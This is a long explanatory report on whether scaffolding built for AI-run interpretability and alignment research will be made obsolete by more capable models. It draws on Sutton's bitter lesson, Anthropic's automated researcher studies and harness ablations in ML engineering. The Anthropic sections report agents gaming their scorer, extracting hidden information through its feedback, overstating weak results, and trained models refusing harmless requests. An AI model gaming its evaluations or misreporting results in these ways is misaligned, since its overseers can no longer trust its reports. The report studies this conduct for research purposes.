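# The bitter-lesson objection to preparing interpretability research for future AI

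## What the objection says and what it is aimed at

Interpretability research studies a neural network's weights and activations to explain or predict its behaviour. People still do most of this work, but some of them want to organise the field now so that AI systems can take it over later. They propose preparing workflows, tools, data and tests for those systems to use. Research scaffolding is a convenient name for these preparations.

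The bitter-lesson objection is that preparing interpretability research for future AI will mostly be wasted effort, because more capable models will organise the work for themselves. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has predicted that this preparation will be "bitter-lessoned". The term comes from Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argued that general methods that use more computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain. Defenders of preparation reply that shared infrastructure and verified data outlast any particular model.

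### Why people expect AI to do the work

A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that training sets, and the activations are the intermediate values that the network computes on a given input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean because training doesn't label them.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the few components of a model that produce a given behaviour. A component can be a whole layer, a single neuron or an attention head, which is a part of a language model that carries information from one word's position to another. A set of components that together carry out one task is called a circuit. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), for instance, focuses on attention heads because earlier studies had found that they capture relations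 between the entities in a text.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that finding out what each part of a circuit does has usually taken several researchers a lot of time, because they have to spot patterns across large volumes of results, guess at an explanation and write new prompts to test it. The number of people who can do this limits how much of it gets done. But the work suits machines unusually well. Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it "a dream problem for research agents" because most of the experiments run entirely on a computer, they need only a model and some compute, and further experiments can test the resulting causal claims.

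Agents already do some interpretability research. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company gave its agent a genomics model, a set of features extracted from that model and the genome of *E. coli*, and told it to find interesting features. The agent found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, which human researchers had already reported in a preprint. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes a larger claim. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such labels can guarantee a complete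 picture of what a neuron does. Still, people would rather hand over the work of going through neurons one by one.

### A running example

A language model given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" will probably continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Published research on GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, attributes the model's answer to 18 attention heads in six groups.

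A researcher who wants to get to an answer like that starts with a hypothesis, say that one particular head looks for the name that occurs only once and passes it forward. She then records activations. The head's attention pattern shows how much weight it gives to each earlier word. Another reading, the logit lens, translates an intermediate state of the network into its vocabulary, as though the network had to answer at that point. For a state *h* the formula is

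p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

where LN is the network's final normalisation step, W_U is the matrix that turns internal states into a score for every word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Recordings can mislead, because a head may attend to "Mary" without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, the researcher replaces some of the activations, a technique called activation patching. She runs the original prompt, then a second one in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". She then reruns the original prompt, replacing that one head's output with its output from the second run. If this makes "John" more likely relative to "Mary", the head contributes to the answer. If the likelihoods don't change, either the head doesn't contribute or another head compensates for it.

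After doing this for every head, she gives each one a short label and groups heads with the same function. Then she tests the explanation on new prompts to see whether the head behaves the same way with a different verb ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to"), when both people act, or when one person appears twice.

Haklay and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, for this labelling work. The agent receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in the circuit. In each round it reviews the latest results, writes down three to five hypotheses and picks the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

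### What people could prepare

Suppose a team expects a much better agent in a year or two and wants it to do thousands of analyses like this one. The team could begin by writing a workflow, a prescribed order of steps that the agent must follow. Every workflow depends on a decomposition, a division of the research task into subtasks that people fix in advance. (This report calls splitting the network itself into parts "decomposition of the network".) In Haklay and colleagues' system, a person chooses the circuit, the agent examines each component separately, and a model then groups the descriptions. An agent that examines heads one at a time will have trouble noticing two heads that only work in combination. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a larger plan, in which eight research questions form one complete pipeline that starts by translating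 a domain expert's query into testable hypotheses about a model's internals.

The team could also choose the agent's primitives, which are the basic operations it is offered, such as reading a file, running code or replacing an activation. Haklay and colleagues offer four: the logit lens, activation patching, attention patterns and a numbered list of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt. The agent decides which to use and on what text, but it can't make a different measurement if the question requires one. An agent with a general primitive for running code could write that measurement itself.

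Another category is access software, which lets the agent reach the network's internals. TransformerLens, the library underneath those four tools, is one example. Goodfire's main advice is to give agents a live notebook, a session in which an agent loads a large model once and keeps it in memory, so that a trivial error no longer means rerunning the whole script. Documentation also belongs in this category, and it is often missing. *Automating AI safety what we can do today* reports trying to index the documentation of safety-research packages for a coding agent and finding either no documentation of the code's functions or documentation in a format that the agent's software could not index well.

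Stored data (prompts, recorded activations and labels from earlier studies) would save the agent from repeating earlier work. Haklay and colleagues do this on a small scale by computing attention patterns and logit-lens readings for ten prompts before the agent's first round.

The last thing to prepare is a set of tests with known answers. Some can come from published research, and Haklay and colleagues use six earlier circuit analyses as their answer key. Others can come from networks built to have a known mechanism. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) cites InterpBench, a collection of such networks, which are partly artificial transformers (the standard design for language models). Tests like these count as verified data only if someone has checked their correctness independently of the system that will use them, and publication doesn't guarantee that they are correct. The published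 analysis of Pythia-160M, another small language model, describes one head as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested that head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They also found signs that Opus 4.1 had memorised the published answers for at least one of the six tasks.

All of this reaches a model through a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. The language model inside the harness is called its backbone. People can replace the backbone in an afternoon, but a harness that suited the old one may not suit the new one.

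### Sutton's four fields

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better than those that can't. Researchers nevertheless tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge of the domain would be about the only way to improve a system.

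Sutton's first case is chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive, deep search. Most researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they took the defeat badly. They said that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search by exploiting human knowledge and special features of the game, and Sutton judged all of it "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. Learning from self-play also mattered, because it gave programs their own estimate of how good a position was.

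In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their systems. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech statistically and need much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning has since removed even more of the built-in knowledge. Computer vision researchers likewise abandoned edge detectors, generalised cylinders (simple solids from which a program would assemble an object) and SIFT features (hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image). According to Sutton, modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter all over the image, and certain kinds of invariance.

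He finds a general pattern in these histories. Building in knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. Later the gains level off, the built-in knowledge even holds back progress, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead. He therefore recommends building in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity, and leaving the discoveries to the system.

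Chess supports the bitter lesson less clearly than Sutton suggests. In rough notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second but judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. One of these, about rooks behind pawns, was critical in the second game against Kasparov. Hand-made features disappeared only two decades later, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he says he has no evidence for this.

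His complaint is that "ultimately", the word Sutton's thesis depends on, could mean five years or a hundred. The difference matters a good deal for interpretability, where people preparing for AIs to do research are often planning for the next two or three years. The mixed approach also hasn't always lost in the end. Drew Breunig's counter-example in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* is Stockfish, the leading chess program since 2020, which puts a small purpose-trained network inside a conventional search program.

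Everything on Sutton's list of losses was part of the system that solved the problem, and the four fields kept what was outside it. Chess programmers kept the rules and the definition of a win, and speech researchers went on to train on far larger sets of recordings. Breunig makes the related point that in these fields the objective is easy to quantify and the task is easy to represent as data, and that the bitter lesson does not apply without sufficient data.

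### Whose knowledge?

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton. The "soft" reading is that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all you need. She doubts that many language researchers are seriously committed to the hard reading. Her slides include an old joke in the spirit of the soft reading, by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of statistical speech recognition: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up."

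Rogers asks whose knowledge Sutton means. He is clearly talking about the researchers who build the system, which leaves what she calls a giant loophole for the knowledge in the training data. Large language models depend on text that people wrote, and the quality of that text depends on why they wrote it. In chess or Go, a program can generate its own data by playing, choose where to explore and get information of uniform quality. Rogers therefore argues that scaling has made language models more dependent on human knowledge. Sutton himself is undecided. In a September 2025 podcast interview, he said that these models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he wondered whether systems that learn from experience would supersede them.

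Interpretability research involves both running experiments and judging explanations. The experiments are like chess moves, in that an agent can patch any head on any prompt as often as its compute allows and get an exact result each time. But no rule settles whether "passes forward the name that occurs once" is the right description of a head. Goodfire ran into this problem with its agents. A software agent can run a test suite until everything passes, but research has no such verifiable reward, and the agents erred towards optimism. One described an F1 score of 0.5 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal", and others took flawed results at face value, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug. Sutton's history is therefore a better guide to running experiments than to judging explanations.

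### A separate claim about interpretability itself

People also use Sutton's essay to argue against interpretability as a whole. They say that improvements from understanding networks are highly customised products of human insight, so scaling will eventually beat them and interpretability will never lead to lasting improvements in models.

Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, denies that such improvements have to be customised. His example is positional encoding, which a transformer uses to keep track of word order. The early scheme gave each position in the text an absolute code. Researchers found its limits by studying the transformer and its learned representations, and developed schemes that scale better and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts says that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough, and that nobody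 had to build in any assumptions about knowledge. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes a similar case for the company's own method, which uses interpretability during training to select what a model learns from each example. The essay argues that this method is consistent with the bitter lesson because it puts more computation into backpropagation, the general procedure by which networks learn.

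Potts's logic seems sound, and one good example is enough to refute "never". His example is weaker as evidence for the field, because he counts the work on positional encodings as interpretability only "in a broad sense", which would include most careful study of neural networks. Goodfire is describing its own product plans, which it says are at a very early stage.

Potts is defending what interpretability finds and its use to people who build models, whereas the objection to preparation concerns how the research is done. He could be entirely right even if every workflow that people write for AI researchers is discarded.

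### The argument, step by step

Aimed at research scaffolding, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scaffolding encodes the limits of present models. People fix the subtasks, the order of steps and the tools because today's agents plan badly, lose track or cut corners.
2. Those limits will go, and soon.
3. A model that no longer has them, and that plans for itself, does better without the scaffolding.
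4. So the effort that went into the scaffolding is wasted.

Some scaffolding fits the first two premises very well. Goodfire has had one agent criticise another's finished experiments, and has used a live critic to catch shortcuts as they happen. Both checks exist because of the optimism described above, and Goodfire expects many of these faults to "go away as base models become more capable".

The third premise could come true in two ways. A better model might do the same kind of work in a better order than anyone prescribed. Goodfire's researchers already find that they cannot reduce the most ambitious questions to a checklist. Or a model might interpret a network directly from its weights, without doing that work. David Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, asked why researchers don't simply train a network to do this. The idea sounds less naive now.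 Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, describes *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a paper by Rikiya Takehi and three co-authors, which found that frontier models, particularly OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can read and modify the raw weights of a network given to them as text. If that worked on large networks, nobody would need a patching tool or a list of heads. But a network whose weights fit into a prompt is far smaller than any language model that people worry about, and someone would still have to check the model's interpretation.

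A prepared component counts as bypassed when a newer model does as well or better without it. The third premise is the stronger claim that the model does better without it. An unused component only wastes some of its builders' time, but one that holds the model back keeps doing harm until somebody notices and removes it. Sutton warns of this harm when he says that built-in knowledge can inhibit progress.

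### The reply, and which premise each part denies

One can defend preparation without defending all of it. The central part of the reply is that premise 1, that scaffolding encodes the limits of present models, is false for infrastructure and data. Software that loads a large network across several machines and returns its activations is needed because of the network's size, so a brilliant agent needs it as much as a mediocre one. Goodfire advises against getting "too hung up" on building for agents, since the more agents resemble colleagues, the more they need what human teams already need, such as readable code and good documentation. The same reasoning applies to data. If patching a certain head in GPT-2 Small changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", that fact stays true whichever model reads the record.

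An objector can say that a strong model will write its own access software in an hour and rerun the experiment in a minute. That's a fair point, and it means the value of preparing something now depends on how hard it would be to replace. Anything a new model can easily remake isn't worth much, however well it works. Records that took scarce compute or expert judgement are more worth keeping, but they can lose relevance even if they stay accurate, as the facts about GPT-2 Small will when people stop caring about that model.

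According to the reply, premise 3, that a model which plans for itself does better without what people prepared, is also false for verified data. A researcher who plans well can still reach a wrong conclusion, so even an AI researcher needs something outside itself to check its conclusions against. The weakness in this reply is that if the answers are on the internet, the next model may have memorised them in training, and the test would then measure recall.

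Premise 2, that the limits will disappear, is false for limits that lie with people. Tan says that in 2025 the bottleneck shifted from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting them, and Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck. Goodfire's agent saves every experiment as a labelled, timestamped notebook that a person can look through. The next model will not make that person read faster, so the format will stay useful as long as people do the reviewing. If people leave the reviewing to AI too, this part of the reply will be much weaker.

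One can also grant all three premises and deny that the conclusion follows. A workflow that a new model bypasses after a year may have justified the effort of building it within six months. Sutton says that building in knowledge always helps in the short term. But he adds that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, so the workflow was worth building only if it was more useful than whatever its builders would otherwise have done.

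People can measure, at least in part, how much of this holds for a given piece of scaffolding. They usually use an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component and holds the rest fixed to measure what that component contributes. To test premise 3, one would run the same backbone with and without the scaffolding, then repeat the comparison with a newer backbone.

Haklay and colleagues did something close to the first half of this on the running example. They compared their free agent with a fixed procedure that also used Opus 4.1. The procedure applied every tool to ten prompts, with ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts for the patching, and then had the model interpret all the results in a single pass. The two systems performed about equally well across the six tasks. Letting the model plan its own experiments therefore brought no consistent gain, although premise 3 would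 lead one to expect one. This result deserves only limited weight, because answers that the model had memorised or could guess would raise both scores and hide a real difference, and Opus 4.1 is by now an old model. The code is public, so somebody could repeat the comparison with a model from 2026.

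## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: a fixed workflow against none

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tested agents with and without a fixed workflow, using a newer model than Opus 4.1 and a much longer task than labelling attention heads. The task came from alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, rather than from interpretability. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on it in parallel for five days. They report that agents did better when nobody prescribed their steps, as one would expect from premise 3 of the objection. But the paper gives much less evidence for this than for the agents' overall success, and the agents that succeeded had plenty of other research scaffolding.

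### The task and its score

Researchers call the problem weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labels training examples, and a larger model learns from those labels even though many are wrong. Ideally the larger model performs as well as it would have with correct labels. The small model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The main experiment used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion, as the strong student. The student had to judge which of two chat replies was better. A training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try many ideas.

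The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research*, a summary of the project's code, gives the formula as

PGR = (transfer accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong accuracy − weak accuracy)

Weak accuracy is the teacher's own accuracy. Strong accuracy is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and transfer accuracy is its accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher judges 60% of pairs correctly and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, which is a PGR of 0.23. At 79.4%, the PGR would be 0.97.

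The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are real. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 after five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The two people were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent their own and start from the people's code. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scorer. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 is therefore probably due to luck or overfitting.

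Still, a gap that large is hard to explain away, and the agents' best method also worked on problems they hadn't been optimising for. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that this method scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

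### When people prescribed the steps

While developing the system, the team tried a fixed workflow. The agents had to propose ideas, write a plan, write the code, run a smoke test (a brief trial to see whether the code works at all), train the model in full, analyse the results and start again. The agents did worse with this workflow than with none.

Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents handled ideas that depended on an untested hypothesis. The fixed sequence made agents go straight from planning to full training. Agents that could choose their own steps first tested the hypothesis with quick, small experiments, and ran full training only if it held up.

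For example, one of the agents' methods keeps only the training examples whose label from the teacher fits with how the student internally groups similar examples, on the theory that such labels are more often right. An agent could check fairly quickly whether the labels fit those groupings at all and, if they don't, skip the training, which can take up to two hours. The smoke test wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only catches broken code.

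All of this comes from the team's development logs. Wen and colleagues report seeing the pattern consistently across many development runs, but they did not validate it at full scale. They also publish no effect sizes, so the workflow might have lowered the agents' scores by a tenth or by most of their value. Anthropic's summary says that too much structure hurt the agents' progress "badly", and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats the finding, but neither adds evidence. Without a comparison with an older model, we also can't tell from the logs whether the workflow would once have helped, which is an assumption behind premise 1, that scaffolding encodes the limits of present models.

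The team acted on the finding by running the main experiment without a workflow. But it had tried one particular workflow, and a better one might have told the agents to test their riskiest assumption first. An objector would answer that the agents already did this on their own, so the better workflow would only have them do what they would have done without it.

### Ideas in advance, evolutionary search and shared results

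The same logs cover three other design choices, and the evidence has the same weaknesses. One was to have Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. The agents made much less progress this way. Many of the ideas were variations on self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed this. Others sounded principled but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Claude wrote the ideas, so the problem can't have been people building in their own knowledge. The agents were committing to plans before they had results to judge them by, which was also the problem with the fixed workflow.

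The team also considered evolutionary search, in which a program selects and mutates ideas according to their PGR. It can maintain variety by giving extra weight to neglected directions, but it uses only the final score. If an idea scores badly because training became numerically unstable, the program may abandon the whole direction, whereas an agent can read the training log, change a setting and try again. Wen and colleagues prefer to rely on the agent, partly because its judgement, unlike a hand-written search rule, will improve as models improve. This reasoning is very close to the bitter-lesson objection, although Sutton counts search among the general methods that succeed.

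The team also tried three ways for agents to find each other's results: a database with keyword search, then a remote search tool that allowed more flexible queries, and finally a copy of all the findings as files in each agent's own workspace. The local files worked best. Even with the more flexible tool, agents mostly typed in keywords, which find only what an agent already knows to look for. With the files, agents could browse and come across results they wouldn't have thought to search for. This fits the defence of preparation fairly well, since the record of past experiments was worth keeping even though the search tools built around it limited what agents found.

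### What people supplied

Anthropic tested only one kind of help in a full experiment: starting directions. It ran two teams of nine agents and gave each agent in one team a different direction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes the report's description of these directions as "very ambiguous and short", with the example of combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model already knows without using labels). Anthropic mentions one agent directed to use interpretability tools and another directed to think about reweighting the data.

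The team with directions improved faster and finished higher. Without them, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of method, mainly self-training, and finished at almost three times the human baseline, or somewhere below 0.69. There was only one team in each condition, and agents within a team read each other's results, so this is more like a comparison of two cases than of eighteen. It still suggests why a vague direction might help when a workflow or a list of ideas hurts. A direction leaves each agent free to plan, and it counters the tendency of nine copies of the same model to think of the same things.

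People also supplied working code for the baseline methods, helper functions for training and running models, a sandbox (an isolated workspace) for each agent, a shared forum, and storage for code. They kept the important logs outside the sandboxes so that an agent couldn't delete them by accident. They also removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and had a remote server calculate the scores.

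The April study did not ablate these parts, so it can't show how much each contributed. Opus 4.6 could presumably have written the helper functions itself, but a scorer it wrote would not have been independent.

People did important work on the tests, although Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that their only meaningful role was proposing research directions. The team built three datasets, each with a separate test split from harder or different sources, and tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away. In the coding data, for example, it balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't do well just by guessing that solutions to hard problems are wrong.

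### Gaming and the move to production

Even so, the agents gamed the scorer. They exploited accidental patterns in the data and used the scorer's feedback to extract information that was meant to be hidden from them. No one on the team had predicted the particular tricks, and agents found new ones after the team patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. The maths and coding datasets were so easy to exploit that the team optimised only on the chat data and used the other two to test whether methods transferred.

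One of the agents' methods also failed to carry over to a production model. When the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training infrastructure, the best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, well below the best. The method depends on the untrained student having fairly clear preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of asking for the preferences was too crude and that a better one would have helped. They may be right, but this was one trial of one method, so it is weak evidence of how often the agents' ideas would transfer.

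Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. At about $22 per agent-hour, a team can afford to try many ideas, but how useful the results are depends on whether the score tracks what the team wants and whether agents can raise it without overfitting. Their own experiment is good evidence for this. The agents pushed the score nearly to its maximum, but the one attempt to use their work in production produced no measurable improvement.

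They had also chosen a problem with a single objective score. Much alignment research has no such score, and neither does checking whether a label describes an attention head correctly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that on tasks without such a score, agents are likely to produce convincing research with unnoticed systematic errors, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. They expect these errors to be harder to find than the ones people make. Reading the agents' work may not be much of a safeguard. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on three case studies at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy output, and that researchers who looked through the logs often got the wrong impression.

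### The August follow-up prescribed more

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) prescribed more of the workflow than the April study had, despite what that study had found about workflows. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents looked for a way to train a small open model to behave better on three to five public benchmarks.

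The harness began with a literature review by four separate agents. Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each repeating the same round of steps. The agent read the review and the leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and described the top one in a short paper with at least five references. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, submitted it for scoring and posted the result. Each round was a new session, so the agent relied on a memory file for a record of what it had already tried.

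In outline, this is the loop of proposing, planning, coding, training and analysing that had done badly in development. The agents could still choose almost any training technique and build their own data, and a fixed order is probably less of a handicap when a full training run takes only half an hour. But much of the procedure exists for the people checking the work. Agents produce far more methods than a person could rerun, so each needs a description that a person can follow. Writing the description before the results are in stops an agent from inventing a rationale afterwards, and the monitor enforces bans on using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. These steps would still be needed with a better planner, so they are a counter-example to premise 2, that the limits that make scaffolding necessary will soon disappear.

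The agents improved the target model on all ten failures, and for each one the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A comparison with 28 human researchers is less informative, because the people had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

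None of this shows that the workflow helped, since Chen and colleagues did not run the same agents without it. They did run sycophancy experiments with other parts of the harness removed. The full harness closed 23.3% of the gap, and removing the shared forum lowered this to 17.1%. Without the internet or the literature review, the agents closed 20.7%, and restoring only a stored copy of the review raised that to 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the version on Anthropic's blog) reports that repeating a run changes the score by more than these differences. Measuring the effect of each part would take many more runs, as would comparing harnesses with the same model and budget.

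The follow-up has better evidence on starting points. Thirty runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. On jailbreaks, the follow-up also compared teams of five agents given no human idea, one shared idea or five different ones, with seven runs of each. The teams without human ideas did slightly better than both other groups. Five different ideas made the search more varied at first, but that difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

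The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that Opus 4.8 no longer needs the starting directions that helped Opus 4.6 a few months earlier. The August agents worked on other problems and had a literature review to draw on. They also received detailed proposals instead of vague directions, and detailed ideas had already appeared to work less well in the April logs. A cleaner test would give Opus 4.8 the original task, with and without the original directions.

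In a test closer to production, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. This is much better than the 0.5 points in April, though the agents were optimising for the same automated audit that produced the final score.

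The choice of evaluation made the clearest difference. When a team of agents had only one benchmark to optimise for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model is processing), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. The negative figure means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one. Three more teams, each with a single jailbreak benchmark, also improved on their own benchmark but on average gained almost nothing elsewhere. Some of their highest scores came from models that had simply learned to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In the main runs, the agents had several benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers accepted each benchmark only after reading about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses.

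## Machine-learning engineering: elaborate harnesses against a single coding session

The Anthropic team found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow, but the finding came from development logs and had no effect sizes. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, ran a more careful test in machine-learning engineering. They kept the models, hardware and amount of time the same and changed only the harness. With the stronger models, none of four elaborate published harnesses did significantly better than one long coding session with a few basic tools, but one did with the weakest model.

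Most of the results come from MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a given dataset. In one competition, the aim is to recognise individual whales from photographs of their tails. The agent gets training data and a task description, and submits predictions for test examples whose answers it can't see. Its score determines its percentile, which is the share of human entries that did worse, and whether it earns a medal.

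### Why earlier harnesses grew so elaborate

The first agents for machine-learning engineering used a language model through a chat interface, which only takes in and returns text. The model couldn't run its code, look at the data or react to errors by itself, so an outer program had to run each script, record its score, return any error message and ask for another version.

A harness that stores many scripts also has to choose which one to improve next. Since 2025 the usual method has been tree search, in which each script is a node and its revisions are branches. Builders then added memory, because runs last a day or more and the record of past attempts keeps growing. They added teams of specialised agents because progress tended to stall. MLEvolve, a published harness, has six operations for producing a new script, including two that combine the best scripts from several branches. It also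 keeps a searchable memory of earlier attempts and moves from exploring to refining on a preset schedule.

All of this fits premise 1 of the objection, that scaffolding encodes the limits of present models. Brilliantov and colleagues argue that two of those limits have largely gone. Developers now train models to use tools, so a model can debug its own scripts inside a coding environment. And a 24-hour task isn't necessarily long for the model, because training runs take up most of that time and some models can now take in a million tokens at once.

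Earlier results couldn't show whether elaborate harnesses still helped. Teams usually tested their harnesses with different underlying models and hardware. They also rarely ran each task more than three times, although the reported improvements could be smaller than the variation between runs. Repeated runs are rare mainly because they take so much computing time. Three 24-hour runs of all 75 tasks take 5,400 GPU-hours.

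### What the study held fixed

Brilliantov and colleagues used 30 of the 75 competitions. Every run had one A100 GPU, 12 CPU cores and 144 GB of memory. For the ablations, the team rebuilt each kind of component in its simplest form within a single codebase. The backbone in these ablations was GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, except when the team was varying the backbone.

They compared two versions of the harness, A and B, task by task:

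Δ = (1/T) · Σₜ (mean score of A on task t − mean score of B on task t)

where T is the number of tasks. Subtracting within each task stops the large differences in difficulty between tasks from hiding the effect of the harness. The team estimated a 95% interval for Δ by repeatedly resampling the runs, and counted a difference as significant if the interval excluded zero.

### Adding the components one at a time

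The first ablation compared chat with a coding environment. In the chat version, the model received a summary of the data and had to return a complete script, and the harness sent back the error message if the script failed. In the other version, the model could open files, run commands and debug as it went. Both had six hours to produce one submission. Access to the environment greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest backbones, and also helped Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model. This was the largest effect in the study.

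Next came search. The team filled 24 hours with a series of these coding sessions and tried four ways to choose the starting point for each new one. "Chain" continued from the latest solution, "greedy" continued from the one with the best validation score, and "best-of-N" started afresh every time. The fourth, UCB1, is a standard rule for balancing exploration against refinement. It extends the solution n with the highest value of

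R(n) = r / (N − 1) + 0.75 · √(ln(N + 1) / (k + 1))

where N is the number of nodes in the tree and k is the number of times the harness has already revised n directly. The rank r, counted from zero, compares the best score that n or any of its descendants has reached with those of the other nodes. The first term favours solutions that have led somewhere good, and the second favours ones that the harness has seldom revised.

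The choice of strategy made little difference. The largest gap was UCB1's lead of 2.71 percentile points over best-of-N, with an interval from −1.44 to 6.60.

The team then removed the outer search. Its minimal agent, Malena, runs as one coding session for the full 24 hours. Whenever the agent ends a turn early, the harness sends it the remaining time and a prompt to continue. The agent has the usual coding tools, such as those for reading, writing and editing files and running commands. Malena adds tools for registering a submission, checking the hardware and the time left, and running jobs in the background.

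Malena won medals in 59.4% of runs, significantly more than any of the four search strategies. Its lead ranged from 6.6 percentage points over UCB1 and greedy search to 11.9 over best-of-N, but it had no significant lead over UCB1 or greedy search on percentile. Malena was also better at picking its best submission. The one it chose was on average 1.9 percentile points below its best, compared with 6.8 for best-of-N. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that this is because a single session checks all its attempts on the same validation data, whereas separate sessions each choose their own.

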